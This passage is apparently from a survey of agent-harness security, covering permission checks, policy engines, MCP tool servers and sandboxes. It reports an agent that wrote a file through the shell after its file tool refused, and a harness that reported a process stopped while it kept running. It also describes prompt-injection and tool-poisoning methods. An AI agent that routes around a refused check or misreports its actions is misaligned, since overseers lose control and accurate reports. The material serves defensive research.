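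The engine still has to protect the server from hostile input, because it compiles schemas that may come from users or outside tools. In May 2025, vLLM disclosed that it had not properly validated tool descriptions before compiling them, so one malformed request could crash its worker processes. Other users then received errors on later requests, according to OSV's *GHSA-vrq3-r879-7m65* (2025). The fix for this class of flaw is to check each schema against its own exact definition, with limits on size and nesting, before the engine compiles it.

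## Permission checks and policy code

After the harness has parsed a tool call, its policy code allows the call, refuses it or asks a person. If the call has only a few typed arguments, the check can be a simple comparison. A shell command is much harder to check, because the harness has to predict what other programs will do with a string.

### Rules, modes and hooks

Most harnesses start from lists of allowed and blocked commands. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) gives the defaults for one shell tool. Commands such as `git status`, `ls` and `cat` run without approval, the tool blocks `sudo`, `git push` and `rm -rf`, and everything else needs approval. A mode can change such defaults for a whole session. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Gemini CLI has a read-only planning mode, a mode that requires approval for each call, one that approves file edits automatically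 but still requires approval for commands, and one that approves everything automatically.

When rules conflict, the outcome depends on the order in which the harness applies them. Suppose a user's rules forbid `git push` and, further down the list, allow all Git commands. OpenCode applies the last matching rule, so it allows the push. A harness that checks refusals first blocks the push regardless of the order of the two rules. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends deciding refusals before modes, hooks or approval prompts, although its author found that his own harness did not always do so.

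Hooks are small programs that users add to the harness, which runs them before or after a tool call. Mistral Vibe's hooks can deny a call or rewrite its arguments. Rewriting is safe only because the permission check runs afterwards, on the rewritten call. Pi has no built-in permission check, though its example extension adds one in about 80 lines. Hermes blocks twelve patterns of catastrophic command even when the user has turned off approval. It reads the approval setting once, at start-up, so a hijacked model cannot change it later.

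### Why shell commands are hard to check

A command's text alone does not determine which files the command will open. The harness passes the text to a shell, which splits it into words, fills in variables and wildcards, and starts the named programs. Each program then interprets its own options and may read configuration files. In `cat notes/*.txt`, the shell replaces the pattern with the names of the matching files in the folder at that moment, and the operating system follows any links among them.

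A command's name is also a poor guide to whether it is safe. `cat` changes nothing, but it can copy a password file into the conversation. A test runner executes the project's own code, which the agent may have just written, so a rule that allows the test runner allows almost any program. Even a read-only Git command can start another program if a downloaded repository's settings specify one. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* therefore recommends approving read-only Git commands automatically only when neither their options nor the folder they run in can make Git use unverified settings.

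A harness can check an action at four points between the model's text and its effect.

| The check examines | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Command text | Whether a known phrase appears | How the shell will interpret the rest |
| Syntax tree | Which commands and arguments the text contains | Values that exist only at run time, and what each program does |
| Typed arguments | The exact operation and values requested | Anything the tool does beyond its description |
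| System calls | The files and connections a program actually uses | The purpose of the action |

Hermes uses the first method for most commands, with 47 patterns for dangerous ones. A command that matches none of these patterns may still be unsafe.

OpenCode parses each command into a syntax tree, works out the file paths in it and asks the user about any outside the project. *Sema Code* (2026) describes a harness that approves a compound command only if every part begins with an approved command. Both are open to the parser differential, because their parser may interpret the text differently from the shell. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* addresses this by using a strict reading to approve only simple forms that every supported shell interprets identically, and a separate permissive reading to refuse anything that might be dangerous. Most errors then lead only to an unnecessary question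 for the user.

Typed arguments avoid the shell. A deletion tool that accepts a folder and an age has no wildcard to expand, but a developer has to write a tool for every operation the agent needs. Browser agents have a similar problem, because a rule about clicks and keystrokes would mean little. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which checks the web requests that those clicks produce.

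A check on system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system, works for programs in any language, but as with *Kairos*, it reveals little about an action's purpose. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) presents Caper, which tries each command in a copy of the environment, records its system calls and gives a language model a summary about 99% smaller than the raw record. If the model rejects the command, Caper rolls it back. This is better evidence than a prediction of the command's effects from its text, but the reviewing model becomes part of the trusted computing base. A rollback cannot recall data that has left the machine, so a design like this has to hold back network traffic during the trial.

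### Approval prompts and saved permissions

A person can judge purposes that code cannot, but the code that handles the permission prompt is still part of the trusted computing base. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends showing the harness's own warning before the model's description, since a hijacked model can give a reassuring reason for a dangerous command. Each request also needs its own identifier. If the harness keeps only one "current request", a click meant for one action could approve another that has just replaced it. When the user stops the agent, the harness should withdraw every open request so that a late click has no effect.

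Scheduled tasks often run with nobody present to approve actions. The paper's rule in that case is to refuse any action that would need approval. A person counts as present only if their own message started the current turn.

When a user chooses "Always allow" at a permission prompt, the harness saves that answer as a policy rule. The rule can cover the exact command, every command that begins the same way, or a whole tool. OpenCode uses a dictionary of about 130 entries to decide how much the rule covers, so that approving one Git commit allows other commits but not every Git command. A language model generated the dictionary, and an entry that is too broad would save permissions the user never intended. As with other settings, the agent must not be able to change saved permissions, including through its shell.

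### Agents as operating systems

A correct check on one tool does little to protect a file if another tool can reach it. *Ring-0 by Default*, by Xiang Li and colleagues at Nankai and Tsinghua universities, examines this problem by treating coding agents as operating systems. The researchers took 116 mechanisms in 19 subsystems from standard textbooks and looked for the agent's version of each.

Of the 116 verdicts, 11 were matches, meaning that the agent had essentially the same mechanism. In another 65 the mechanism was missing, in 26 it existed but depended on the model's cooperation or on a check that another route bypassed, and in 14 it worked differently. The missing mechanisms were mostly protections, such as separate privilege levels, resource limits and tamper-proof logs. The count gives every mechanism equal weight, so it does not measure risk. The researchers based 84 of the verdicts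 only on their analysis of documentation and design.

Li and colleagues then ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, covering 25 of the mechanisms. Each run used a fresh container with no internet access. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls, which showed what the harness would block regardless of what the model did. In others, the model gpt-6.1-sol chose the actions for all three harnesses. The table groups the results by behavior.

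| Behavior | Result |
|---|---|
| Writing outside the project folder | Gemini CLI's file tool refused in every mode; with approvals off, shell commands succeeded under all three |
| Contacting an internal computer | The fetch tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the address; shell commands got through under all three |
| Editing the agent's own settings | Possible under all three with approvals off, and in Gemini CLI's edit-approving mode |
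| Failure of a reviewing model | Claude Code and Codex blocked the action in all 10 cases |
| Notes from earlier sessions | All three loaded them into the model's input |
| Overwriting a file that had changed since the agent read it | Only Claude Code's file tool refused |
| Resuming a saved session | All three accepted a forged record as a user message; none restored the permission mode |
| False times | All three believed a tool's false time; a false date in a note changed no action |
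| Data left after a task | Web content stayed in the session record; ordinary inspection found nothing else |
| Stopping a background task | Codex succeeded; Claude Code reported success while the process continued; Gemini CLI had no stop tool |
| Sub-agents' permissions | Sub-agents could write outside the folder exactly when their parent could |
| Forged sender labels on sub-agents' reports | Only Codex left them indistinguishable from real ones |
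| Memory and secrets | No memory limits; processes could read keys in other processes' environment variables |

Sixteen of the 25 mechanisms behaved as the analysis had predicted, and results for seven others made the predictions more precise. The remaining two were no longer classified as missing because they turned out to exist in a weak form. Most real-model tests had five runs per configuration, and five identical results are statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. The results apply only to particular product versions, run without their interactive interfaces.

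The file-writing experiment matters most for policy code. With a real model, Gemini CLI's agent wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, four of them after its file tool had refused. No attacker was involved. The model found another way to finish its task. Turning approvals off is the user's choice, and in stricter modes Codex relies on an operating-system sandbox and Claude Code on a prompt. Even so, a user who saw the file tool refuse could easily think the folder boundary was enforced.

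These harnesses generally attach access checks to individual tools, but the rules apply to files and computers that several tools can reach. Anderson's second condition, complete mediation, requires a check on every route to them. A developer can remove the extra routes or send them all through one shared check. For a general shell, the shared check would have to predict what arbitrary programs will do, so the dependable place for it is in the operating system, around the whole process.

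Li and colleagues also applied Anderson's conditions to published defenses. Rules in the prompt met none of the three. Hooks and separate policy engines can meet the first two, but only for the calls that pass through them. A further weakness of a reviewing model is that its input includes text from the agent it judges. The researchers did not try to persuade the reviewing models to approve anything harmful, so the clean result for simulated failures does not show that these models would resist an attack.

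### Progent's rules for tool calls

Policy languages separate the rules from the harness's other code, so people can read and analyze them on their own. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present a language whose rules allow or forbid a named tool under conditions on its arguments. One rule for the office mail agent might be:

```
allow send_email when { to in ["ana@example.com", "ben@example.com"] },
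fallback return "Recipient is not in the address book"
```

When the engine blocks a call, it runs the fallback instead, which can return a message to the model, ask the user or end the run.

1. Select the rules for the named tool.
2. Put the forbid rules before the allow rules.
3. Apply the first rule whose conditions hold.
4. If no rule applies, block the call.

A call therefore goes through only if at least one allow rule matches it and no forbid rule does, and this check uses no model.

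A model drafts the rules because a suitable policy depends on the task. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The first policy permits only searching for that email. Once the agent has read the list, which requires reading recent messages and posting a summary on Slack, the model proposes more permissions. One of the messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which might lead the model to propose permission to send email too.

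Progent applies a proposed policy automatically only if the current policy already allows every call that the new one would allow. It checks this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. The solver searches for a call that the proposed policy allows and the current one does not. If it finds one, the change needs approval. Even if a hostile message misleads the model that drafts the policy, the message therefore cannot expand permissions without approval. In tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

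Shi and colleagues measured how often prompt injections succeeded on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, chat, travel and office tasks.

| Configuration | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defense | 39.9% |
| Model drafts one policy and never updates it | 2.5% |
| Automatic approval of every expansion | 1.0% |
| Person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

On a second benchmark, ASB, successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Completion of ordinary tasks stayed about the same on both benchmarks. Hand-written rules stopped all the remaining ASB attacks, most of which used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

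The 1.0% attack rate does not test Progent's guarantee, because that configuration approved every expansion. The rate was low because the model drafted mostly sensible policies. The guarantee matters when someone reviews expansions or the system denies them all. Denying them all also lowered the attack rate below 1.0%.

Progent covers only the calls that reach it. Users can add its proxy without changing an agent's code, but the proxy misses tools built into the agent. Developers can cover those tools by adding Progent's library to the agent itself. The proxy's gap is the same one Li and colleagues found, although Progent's engine is deterministic and may be working perfectly.

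### AgentSpec's triggers and checks

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses rules that each name a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. For example, a rule can require the agent to ask the user before making a bank transfer to someone who is not a family member. Other responses stop the agent, run a predefined action or prompt the model to reconsider. Changes in the surroundings, such as a car ahead coming too close, can also trigger rules.

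AgentSpec allows an action when no rule applies, whereas Progent blocks it. Forgetting a rule can therefore permit harm in AgentSpec, but in Progent it usually prevents useful work. AgentSpec's conditions are also ordinary Python functions, which makes them part of the trusted computing base. Its "reconsider" response returns the decision to the model, so it provides no protection if the model is hijacked.

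With hand-written rules, AgentSpec caught over 90% of risky programs and stopped every hazardous action in a set of simulated household tasks. The completion rate for safe household tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the rules' conditions took under three milliseconds on average.

### Who writes the policy

When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules, the rules caught 87% of risky programs. Some covered only the sensitive files named in the examples and missed similar ones. For the household tasks, the rules caught 71% of the unsafe cases, and one rule banned pouring any liquid, including water for a houseplant. The engine enforced all these rules correctly.

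Mistakes like these often pass a syntax check. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested policies that a model drafted in a single attempt in Rego, a common policy language. Where the requirements called for a refusal, 62.5% of the drafts expressed it incorrectly. Of the policies that depended on ownership, 60% omitted that condition, so a rule meant for "the assigned nurse" might apply to any nurse. The paper promotes a more structured drafting method, which a weak baseline would make look better, but such errors are plausible in practice.

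A verifier can catch some policy mistakes if a person separately states a limit for it to check the rules against. *RAISE* (2026) gives an example with two rules for issuing payments, written for the Cedar policy engine. One allows payments only during business hours, but the other allows any payment by a finance manager on the company network. A separate requirement says that no payment may happen outside business hours, and the verifier finds a late-night request that the rules would allow despite this requirement. Adding a forbid rule for payments outside business hours fixes the policy.

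Tests can serve the same purpose. Codex lets whoever writes a rule list commands that the rule must and must not match, and checks them when it loads the file. *Reparo* (2026) has one model draft a policy and another derive test requests with expected answers. Both models work from the same code repository, so if the repository doesn't reflect what its owners want, a wrong policy may still pass the tests.

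*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticized an earlier version of Progent because its guarantees depended on correct and complete policies, and because hostile tool results could lead an update to relax those policies. The solver check addresses the second problem when someone reviews expansions. Neither the solver check nor AgentKernel's narrowing limits can correct an initial policy that is too broad.

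### Auditing a whole run

An agent can give a correct answer after reading files it had no permission to read. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 210 tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare and software engineering. Each task is an ordinary request with a list of the tools and records it needs, plus plausible decoys outside its scope. On average, a task has about 8 useful tool permissions and 28 forbidden ones, counted separately for each role in a team of agents.

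The test system records every tool call, data access and message between agents, and compares the environment before and after the run. The agents cannot see the scoring rules or alter the records. This independence matters because, as Li and colleagues found, Claude Code and Codex could rewrite their own session records when approvals were off.

The overall score multiplies compliance with permissions by a weighted average of task completion (70%), valid intermediate steps (15%) and stability under disturbances such as prompt injection (15%). An agent with a compliance score of 0.6 therefore gets at most 0.6 overall.

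Liu and colleagues found that completing tasks was not associated with staying within permissions across ten harness configurations. Violations accumulated as runs grew longer, and most involved either data access or information passed between agents. Teams of agents had more opportunities for such violations than single agents did.

These results depend on both what the model attempted and what the harness permitted. A cooperative model could score well in a harness that enforces nothing, because it might never try a forbidden call. To find out what the harness enforces, a tester has to issue forbidden calls deliberately, as Li and colleagues did when they replaced the model with a script.

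## Tool servers, plugins and skills

Many approved tool calls leave the harness and run in software that somebody else wrote. Users install this software to give the agent new abilities, such as searching a customer database or posting to Slack. It usually comes as a tool server, a plugin, a hook or a skill. Barbaste and colleagues examined eleven harnesses and found skills in nine and support for MCP tool servers in eight.

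### Where the added software runs

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. When a harness connects to an MCP server, the server returns a list of its tools, with a name, a plain-language description and an argument schema for each. The harness adds this list to the tool descriptions it sends the model, and forwards any calls to the server.

The harness starts a local server as a child process on the user's computer. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) points out that such a server runs under the user's identity and inherits the user's environment and access to files. A remote server is a web service on its operator's computer. It can't open the user's files, but it often holds a token for one of the user's online accounts.

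A plugin is a package that extends the harness. If the harness loads it into its own process, the plugin has the same power over the policy check as a compromised library. Plugins and hooks can also spread between products, because Codex copied the names of Claude Code's hooks and OpenHands reads Claude Code's plugin format.

A skill is mostly text. Pirch and colleagues explain that the model reads a skill and decides at run time which tools to call. The harness doesn't execute the skill, which doesn't define a fixed workflow, contrary to common belief. However, a skill can also bundle programs. Marketplaces offer over a million skills, and in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones.

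| Extension | Where it runs | Credentials | Policies that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local tool server | Its own process on the user's computer | The user's, plus any keys in its environment | Any rule about things the user's account can reach, unless a sandbox confines it |
| Remote tool server | The operator's computer | A token for the user's account, or the operator's own | Rules about that account and about data the agent sends |
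| Plugin loaded into the harness | The harness's process | The harness's | Every rule the harness enforces |
| Hook | Usually a process the harness starts | The user's | As for a local server, plus any rule the hook checks |
| Skill text | The model's input | None | None |
| Program inside a skill | Wherever the agent runs commands | Whatever those commands can use | As for a local server |

Suppose the small office from the earlier example installs a weather server, which has no part in sending mail. If the server runs locally under the user's account and can read the stored mail password, the rule about known addresses still depends on it. The same server run remotely, with no access to the password, is outside the trusted computing base for that rule.

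### The confused deputy

A tool server can break a rule even when its code isn't malicious and its credentials are valid. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic case, which the programmer Norm Hardy described in 1988. A compiler had permission to write usage statistics into a system directory that also contained the billing file. A user who had no access to the billing file asked the compiler to write its debugging output there. The compiler did so using its own permission and overwrote the billing data.

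The paper defines a confused deputy by four conditions. For a user *U*, a deputy *D* and a privilege *p* (permission to do a particular thing to a particular object):

1. *U* does not have *p*.
2. *D* has *p*.
3. *U* sends *D* a request.
4. *D* uses *p* as a consequence of the request.

All four conditions hold in the following example. Suppose a company runs a tool server with a token that can read all its software projects. Ana, a contractor, is allowed to see only the website project. She asks her agent to summarize an issue there, and text planted in the issue makes the model request a payroll file instead. The server forwards the request with its token, the hosting service accepts the token, and the payroll file enters Ana's conversation.

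Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* that a service behind an MCP server can't check a caller's permission by itself, because it sees only the server's identity, not the agent or person behind the call. Some servers make no authorization check. Many others check once, save the result and apply it to every later caller. Only a minority tie permission to the caller. The researchers found missing, saved or reused authorization in 46.4% of the 6,137 servers they studied.

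Capability tokens are the traditional answer. According to *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026), they solve the single-request form of the problem by combining the name of a resource with the authority to use it. Hardy's user would have needed a token for the billing file and had none. In the company's case, the server would use a token that covers only the website project, so the hosting service would refuse the payroll request.

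Even Ana's own token is too broad to stop some attacks. The attacker could use the planted text to request a confidential file that Ana may read but the attacker may not. If the attacker counts as *U*, the agent is now the confused deputy, misusing Ana's permissions. A token limited to the one issue would block this request. The problem is harder over several steps, because a program may then hold authority from several unrelated sources, as an agent connected to five servers does.

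### Enforcing code and persuasive text

An MCP server supplies both code and text, and a designer has to treat them differently. The code determines what a call can do. If a file server is supposed to stay inside one folder, a bug in its path check can let a call reach files outside that folder, even when the harness has correctly approved the call.

The descriptions only influence the model. In an attack called tool poisoning, a hostile description can contain an instruction to read a private file before every weather request. This gives the attacker nothing new if we already assume the model is hijacked, as long as the harness doesn't grant permissions based on a description. MCP also lets a server attach hints to a tool, such as that it only reads data. A harness that skips approval for tools with this hint relies on the server to label them correctly. The user or an administrator should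 assign such labels instead.

Christodorescu and colleagues compare descriptions and skills to the scripts that web pages load from other sites. A browser usually identifies where a script came from, restricts what it can reach and can check that nobody has changed it since the page's developer approved it. Agents have no reliable equivalent of these protections for instructions, and any method they have for limiting an instruction's effect is at best probabilistic.

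*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tries to use descriptions as a defense. Its system, SpellSmith, adds warnings to risky tools' descriptions and asks the model to reconsider each call. With GPT-4o and 792 malicious prompts, the attack success rate fell from 56.6% to 0.04%. Before the reconsideration step, a description that warned of the wrong vulnerability still cut the rate to 9.9%, compared with 21.6% for a generic warning, which suggests that part of the gain came from general caution. Both reported measures are attack success rates, so the results don't show how many legitimate calls the model refused. SpellSmith may help while a server awaits repair, but the flaw remains in the code and a hijacked model can ignore the warning.

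### Three faults and their repairs

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP, cites CVE-2025-6514, a command-injection flaw in mcp-remote. This program connects clients built for local servers to remote ones. The flaw let an untrusted remote server run commands on the user's computer, so every server the user connected to became part of the trusted base for the user's files. The usual fix for this kind of flaw is to strictly validate values from the server and to start other programs without a shell, passing each argument separately.

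CVE-2025-49596 affected MCP Inspector, the MCP project's official debugging tool. The component that starts local servers did not authenticate requests. Version 0.14.1 added a secret session token and a check on where requests come from. The tool could start programs with the developer's permissions, though developers may think of it as separate from the agent.

The third flaw, CVE-2025-5276, was in Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to plain text. It allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact an address that the attacker can't reach directly. The tool checked only that an address was present. Shi and colleagues report that a contributor then limited requests to web addresses outside private networks, but that a user pointed out that the new check was minimal and inherited weaknesses from an earlier project. A firewall that blocks internal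 addresses is a more reliable fix because it doesn't depend on how the server interprets the address.

### How often servers are vulnerable

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) is an early large study of 1,899 open-source servers. A general-purpose scanner found vulnerabilities, most often exposed credentials, in 42 servers. This was reported as 7.2%, so the scan apparently covered only about 583 of the 1,899. A scanner built for MCP reported possible tool poisoning in four of the 73 servers it checked (5.5%).

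Several later studies are larger. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) took a census of the official MCP registry. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for flaws that arise when an agent combines tools. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used language models to search for flaws and then reviewed a sample by hand. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contacted live servers, as did Padilla.

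| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 6,137 servers | Code analysis, with some calls to running servers | 46.4% with insecure authorization |
| Kraishan | 14,353 servers | Pattern matching, corrected with hand-labeled findings | About 7.6% with a high-severity flaw |
| Zha and colleagues | 10,121 servers, 90,200 tools | Code analysis with a language model | 27,123 reports; 124 of 150 sampled reports confirmed |
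| Oliveira and Fiser | About 19,000 repositories | Language models, then manual review | 93 of 2,287 sampled reports confirmed |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | Connection tests | 40.6% with no authentication |
| Padilla | 414 live remote servers | Active tests | 91.8% without OAuth; 68 reportable flaws |

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the source-code scans. It examined 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 new flaws, 67 of which have CVE numbers so far.

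The rates differ mainly because the studies define a flaw differently. Oliveira and Fiser excluded missing authentication because most MCP servers lack it, while Huang and colleagues counted it. Padilla's 91.8% covers only OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access to an account. In Zhou and colleagues' larger sample, about 70% lacked OAuth, but 29% of all servers used a fixed key or token instead.

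Many open servers may also contain little of value. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the ones they inspected were tests or demonstrations, although one exposed over 5,000 customer records. They also found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they tested fully. That sample probably overstates the problem, because they had to leave out 316 servers with strict corporate access controls.

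Automated vulnerability reports need human review. Of 42 possible command injections that Kraishan reviewed, 7 were real. Oliveira and Fiser's models reported 17,558 flaws, and just over 15,000 remained after a second pass. In a sample of 2,287 of these, another model accepted 438 and manual review confirmed 93, or 4.1% of the sample. They applied this percentage to 19,000 repositories and estimated that about 770 were vulnerable, but the percentage is a share of reports, not repositories. Applied to the 15,000 reports, it gives roughly 610 flaws, in a smaller number of repositories because some contain more than one.

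Kraishan found no overt tool poisoning, whereas Hasan and colleagues reported a rate of 5.5%, but both figures are uncertain. Hasan and colleagues counted four cases that were only potential poisoning, and Kraishan's patterns would miss disguised instructions. Kraishan's scanner also recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 repositories, so its result is weak evidence about the others. Ordinary mistakes were far easier to find, with an estimated 6.8% of the scanned servers exposing an unauthenticated network service.

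Reviewing tools one at a time can miss flaws that involve several tools. About 31% of Zha and colleagues' reports involved two or more tools on the same server, and analysts confirmed 19 of the 20 such reports they sampled. A policy that approves each tool separately can therefore allow a combination it was meant to prevent.

Shi and colleagues studied 53 disclosed vulnerabilities in 45 servers. Just over half were command injection and another nine were path traversal. Repairs took 37 days on average and changed about 204 lines. Of 41 repaired flaws, 4 remained exploitable.

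### What the remedies add to the trusted base

Giving each server its own process and credential prevents a fault in one server from exposing another's token. The trusted computing base then also includes the program that starts the servers, the credential store and the operating system's isolation. Oliveira and Fiser recommend restricting file access with containers and network access with firewalls, and handling permissions outside the server. Separate processes do not stop the model from reading a secret through one server and sending it out through another, so the harness still needs a rule about where data may go. A server with many tools may also need to be split into several servers.

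Narrow tokens move part of the enforcement to the service that holds the data. That service must enforce each token's limits, and the system must also trust the authorization server that issues the tokens and the code that chooses their scope. A buggy tool server can then misuse only the access its current token grants. This is often the best tradeoff, because the service that holds the data has to check access anyway.

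The first version of the MCP standard required no authentication. The March 2025 version adopted OAuth for web connections, and the June version required servers to check that each token is meant for them. Servers can still omit authorization entirely. The token check matters because some servers forward a caller's token to another service, which then records the server's actions as those of the token's original holder. Kraishan estimates that 0.5% of servers do this.

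Users can pin servers to a fixed version, as they do with packages, and a signature shows who published that version. The trusted computing base then also includes the publisher's signing key, the code that verifies the signature and the person who approves updates. A signature doesn't show that the code is safe, and a pinned server keeps its flaws until somebody approves an update that fixes them.

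Changes are common enough to justify pinning. Of 8,900 servers with more than one version in the official registry, 40.6% had changed a description or destination while keeping the same identifiers, and 370 had moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but a client can't tell a routine move from a takeover. The registry doesn't record versions of tool definitions. Kraishan recommends that clients remember each server's host and package digest and ask the user again when either changes. A client could do the same for tool descriptions. None of this pins the code of a remote server, which its operator can replace without changing the address or the descriptions.

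If users rely on a registry's review of a server, the reviewers, their scanners and the registry's publishing system become part of the trusted base. The median server in Hasan and colleagues' sample has only about 925 lines of code, so a person can read one, though not necessarily its dependencies. The official registry listed 21,643 servers in August 2026, and among those that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. A review therefore has to apply to an exact version, and each new version needs a new review. Popularity is a poor substitute for review, since Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and its number of flaws.

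## Sandboxes, kernels and host programs

A tool server, a shell command or a script inside a skill can reach anything its operating-system account can reach, regardless of what the policy code checked. A sandbox is an operating-system or virtual-machine boundary that reduces this reach without interpreting the tool call. If a file lies outside the boundary, a command can't open it even if the parser misread that command. A rule about that file then depends on the software that enforces the boundary and the settings that define it, rather than on the parser or the policy code.

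Suppose a coding agent runs a project's tests on a developer's Linux laptop, and the rule is that no process the agent starts may read the developer's login keys. The tests are programs the agent may have just edited, so policy code can't predict what they will do. A layer below the harness has to block their access to the keys.

### What each boundary exposes

How much a sandbox adds to the trusted computing base depends on which requests the untrusted program can still make and how much code handles them. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) compares how many of Linux's roughly 350 system calls can reach the host's kernel under three kinds of sandbox. The table adds code sizes from a June 2026 count by the technology blogger sk in *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, from Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020),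 and from rough figures on the vendor Unikraft's page *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine*.

| Boundary | What the untrusted program can use | Code that must work |
|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt (macOS) | System calls and services that the profile permits | The macOS kernel and those services |
| Namespaces and seccomp (Linux) | System calls that the filter permits | The Linux kernel, about 32.4 million lines of source code |
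| Docker container | All but 44 system calls | The same kernel, and Docker |
| gVisor | gVisor's own versions of 274 system calls | gVisor, then the host kernel through 53 to 68 calls |
| Firecracker virtual machine | A few virtual devices | 50,000 lines of Firecracker and about 250,000 of KVM, then the host kernel through 36 calls |

Seatbelt, the sandboxing framework built into macOS, restricts a program with a profile, a list of rules about the files, network addresses and system services the program may use. On Linux, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex use bubblewrap, a program that starts a command inside new namespaces. A namespace determines which files, processes or network interfaces a process can see. Seccomp, a separate kernel feature, limits the system calls a process can make and some of the values it can pass to them.

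In the example, bubblewrap can run the tests in a filesystem that leaves out the folder of keys. If a test tries to open a key by its full path, the kernel returns a "no such file" error.

A sandbox's rules, like Progent's rules for tool calls, are safer when they deny by default, because an omission then stops a legitimate program instead of exposing a file or service.

Narrow filters suit programs that do one job. gVisor's introduction for security researchers points out that a filter general enough for most programs has to leave most of the kernel exposed. A coding agent runs compilers, package installers and whatever else the project contains, so its filter has to be broad.

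### A small harness on a large kernel

A container uses the same kernel features to give a group of processes their own file tree, process list and network connection. Docker's default filter blocks system calls that are obsolete, need administrator rights or ignore namespaces. The remaining 300 or so go straight to the host's kernel, which every container on the machine shares.

The smallest harness described earlier, mini-SWE-agent, has a loop of about 100 lines and can run the model's commands in a Docker container. The container protects the developer's keys only if the Linux kernel, which has about 32 million lines, works correctly. The kernel runs as a single program with full authority over the machine, so a serious flaw in one part can expose the whole machine. gVisor's introduction describes a program confined only by kernel rules as "one system call away from host compromise".

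The problem is somewhat smaller than the kernel's full size suggests. Leemhuis reports in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* that more than half of the code is drivers, and sk counts about 6.35 million lines, including comments and blanks, in the driver for AMD graphics chips alone. A laptop loads only the drivers for its own hardware. Anjali and colleagues counted only 806,318 lines in the kernel they tested, presumably because their tool included only code compiled for their machine. That may be closer to the amount of code an attacker could reach, but it is still far more than Anderson thought anyone could validate. The kernel source also grew by about 563,000 lines between version 7.1 and the first test release of 7.2.

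Anjali and colleagues also recorded which lines of the host kernel ran during four ordinary workloads. Programs used 63,163 lines without a sandbox and more with one: 77,392 under Firecracker, 90,595 in containers and 91,161 under gVisor. These counts cover only code that harmless programs happened to use. An attacker looks for unusual requests, and under gVisor or Firecracker the untrusted program can't send its own requests to the host kernel. The limits on system calls are therefore a better guide to exposure, though they don't show how many flaws lie behind each call.

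### gVisor

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel is called the Sentry. It is an ordinary process written in Go, and it has its own version of each system call it supports. When a test tries to open a file, four things happen.

1. gVisor intercepts the system call before the host kernel can act on it.
2. The Sentry interprets the call and looks for the file in the sandbox's own file tree.
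3. If the file is on the host, the Sentry requests it from a separate process called the Gofer, which has access only to the files the operator has shared.
4. The Sentry makes any host system calls it needs from a short permitted list. If it attempts any other call, the host kernel stops the whole sandbox.

Some calls never involve the host at all. If a test asks for its own process number, the Sentry answers from its own records.

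An attacker who wants the developer's keys would normally have to exploit a flaw in the Sentry and then a second one in the host kernel, and the two share no code. The Sentry is also written in Go, which prevents most of the memory errors common in C. But the Sentry has to reproduce much of Linux, and its code keeps growing. gVisor (2019) reported 237 supported system calls, whereas a later gVisor compatibility table lists 274 for the same type of processor, some only partly supported.

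gVisor's settings can also give an attacker who has taken over the Sentry more access to the host. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, one option lets the Sentry open host files directly, and another lets it create network sockets on the host. gVisor relies on the host and the processor to prevent side-channel attacks, in which a program infers secrets from effects such as timing.

### Virtual machines

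A virtual machine runs a complete second operating system, the guest, on simulated hardware. In the example, an attacker could take over the guest's kernel entirely and still not have the keys, because they are on the host's disk and the guest has its own.

On a Linux host, KVM and a virtual machine monitor maintain this separation. KVM, part of the host's kernel, uses processor features to run the guest in its own memory. The virtual machine monitor, such as QEMU or Firecracker, emulates the devices. Every virtual disk or network card is host code that reads data written by the guest, so it has the same problems as any other parser of hostile input.

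Unikraft contrasts about 250,000 lines of trusted code for a virtual machine with 40 million for a container. The comparison is uneven because the container's figure includes the whole host kernel, while the virtual machine's leaves out the monitor and all of the host kernel except KVM. The host kernel is still present under a virtual machine, but it is much harder for the guest to reach.

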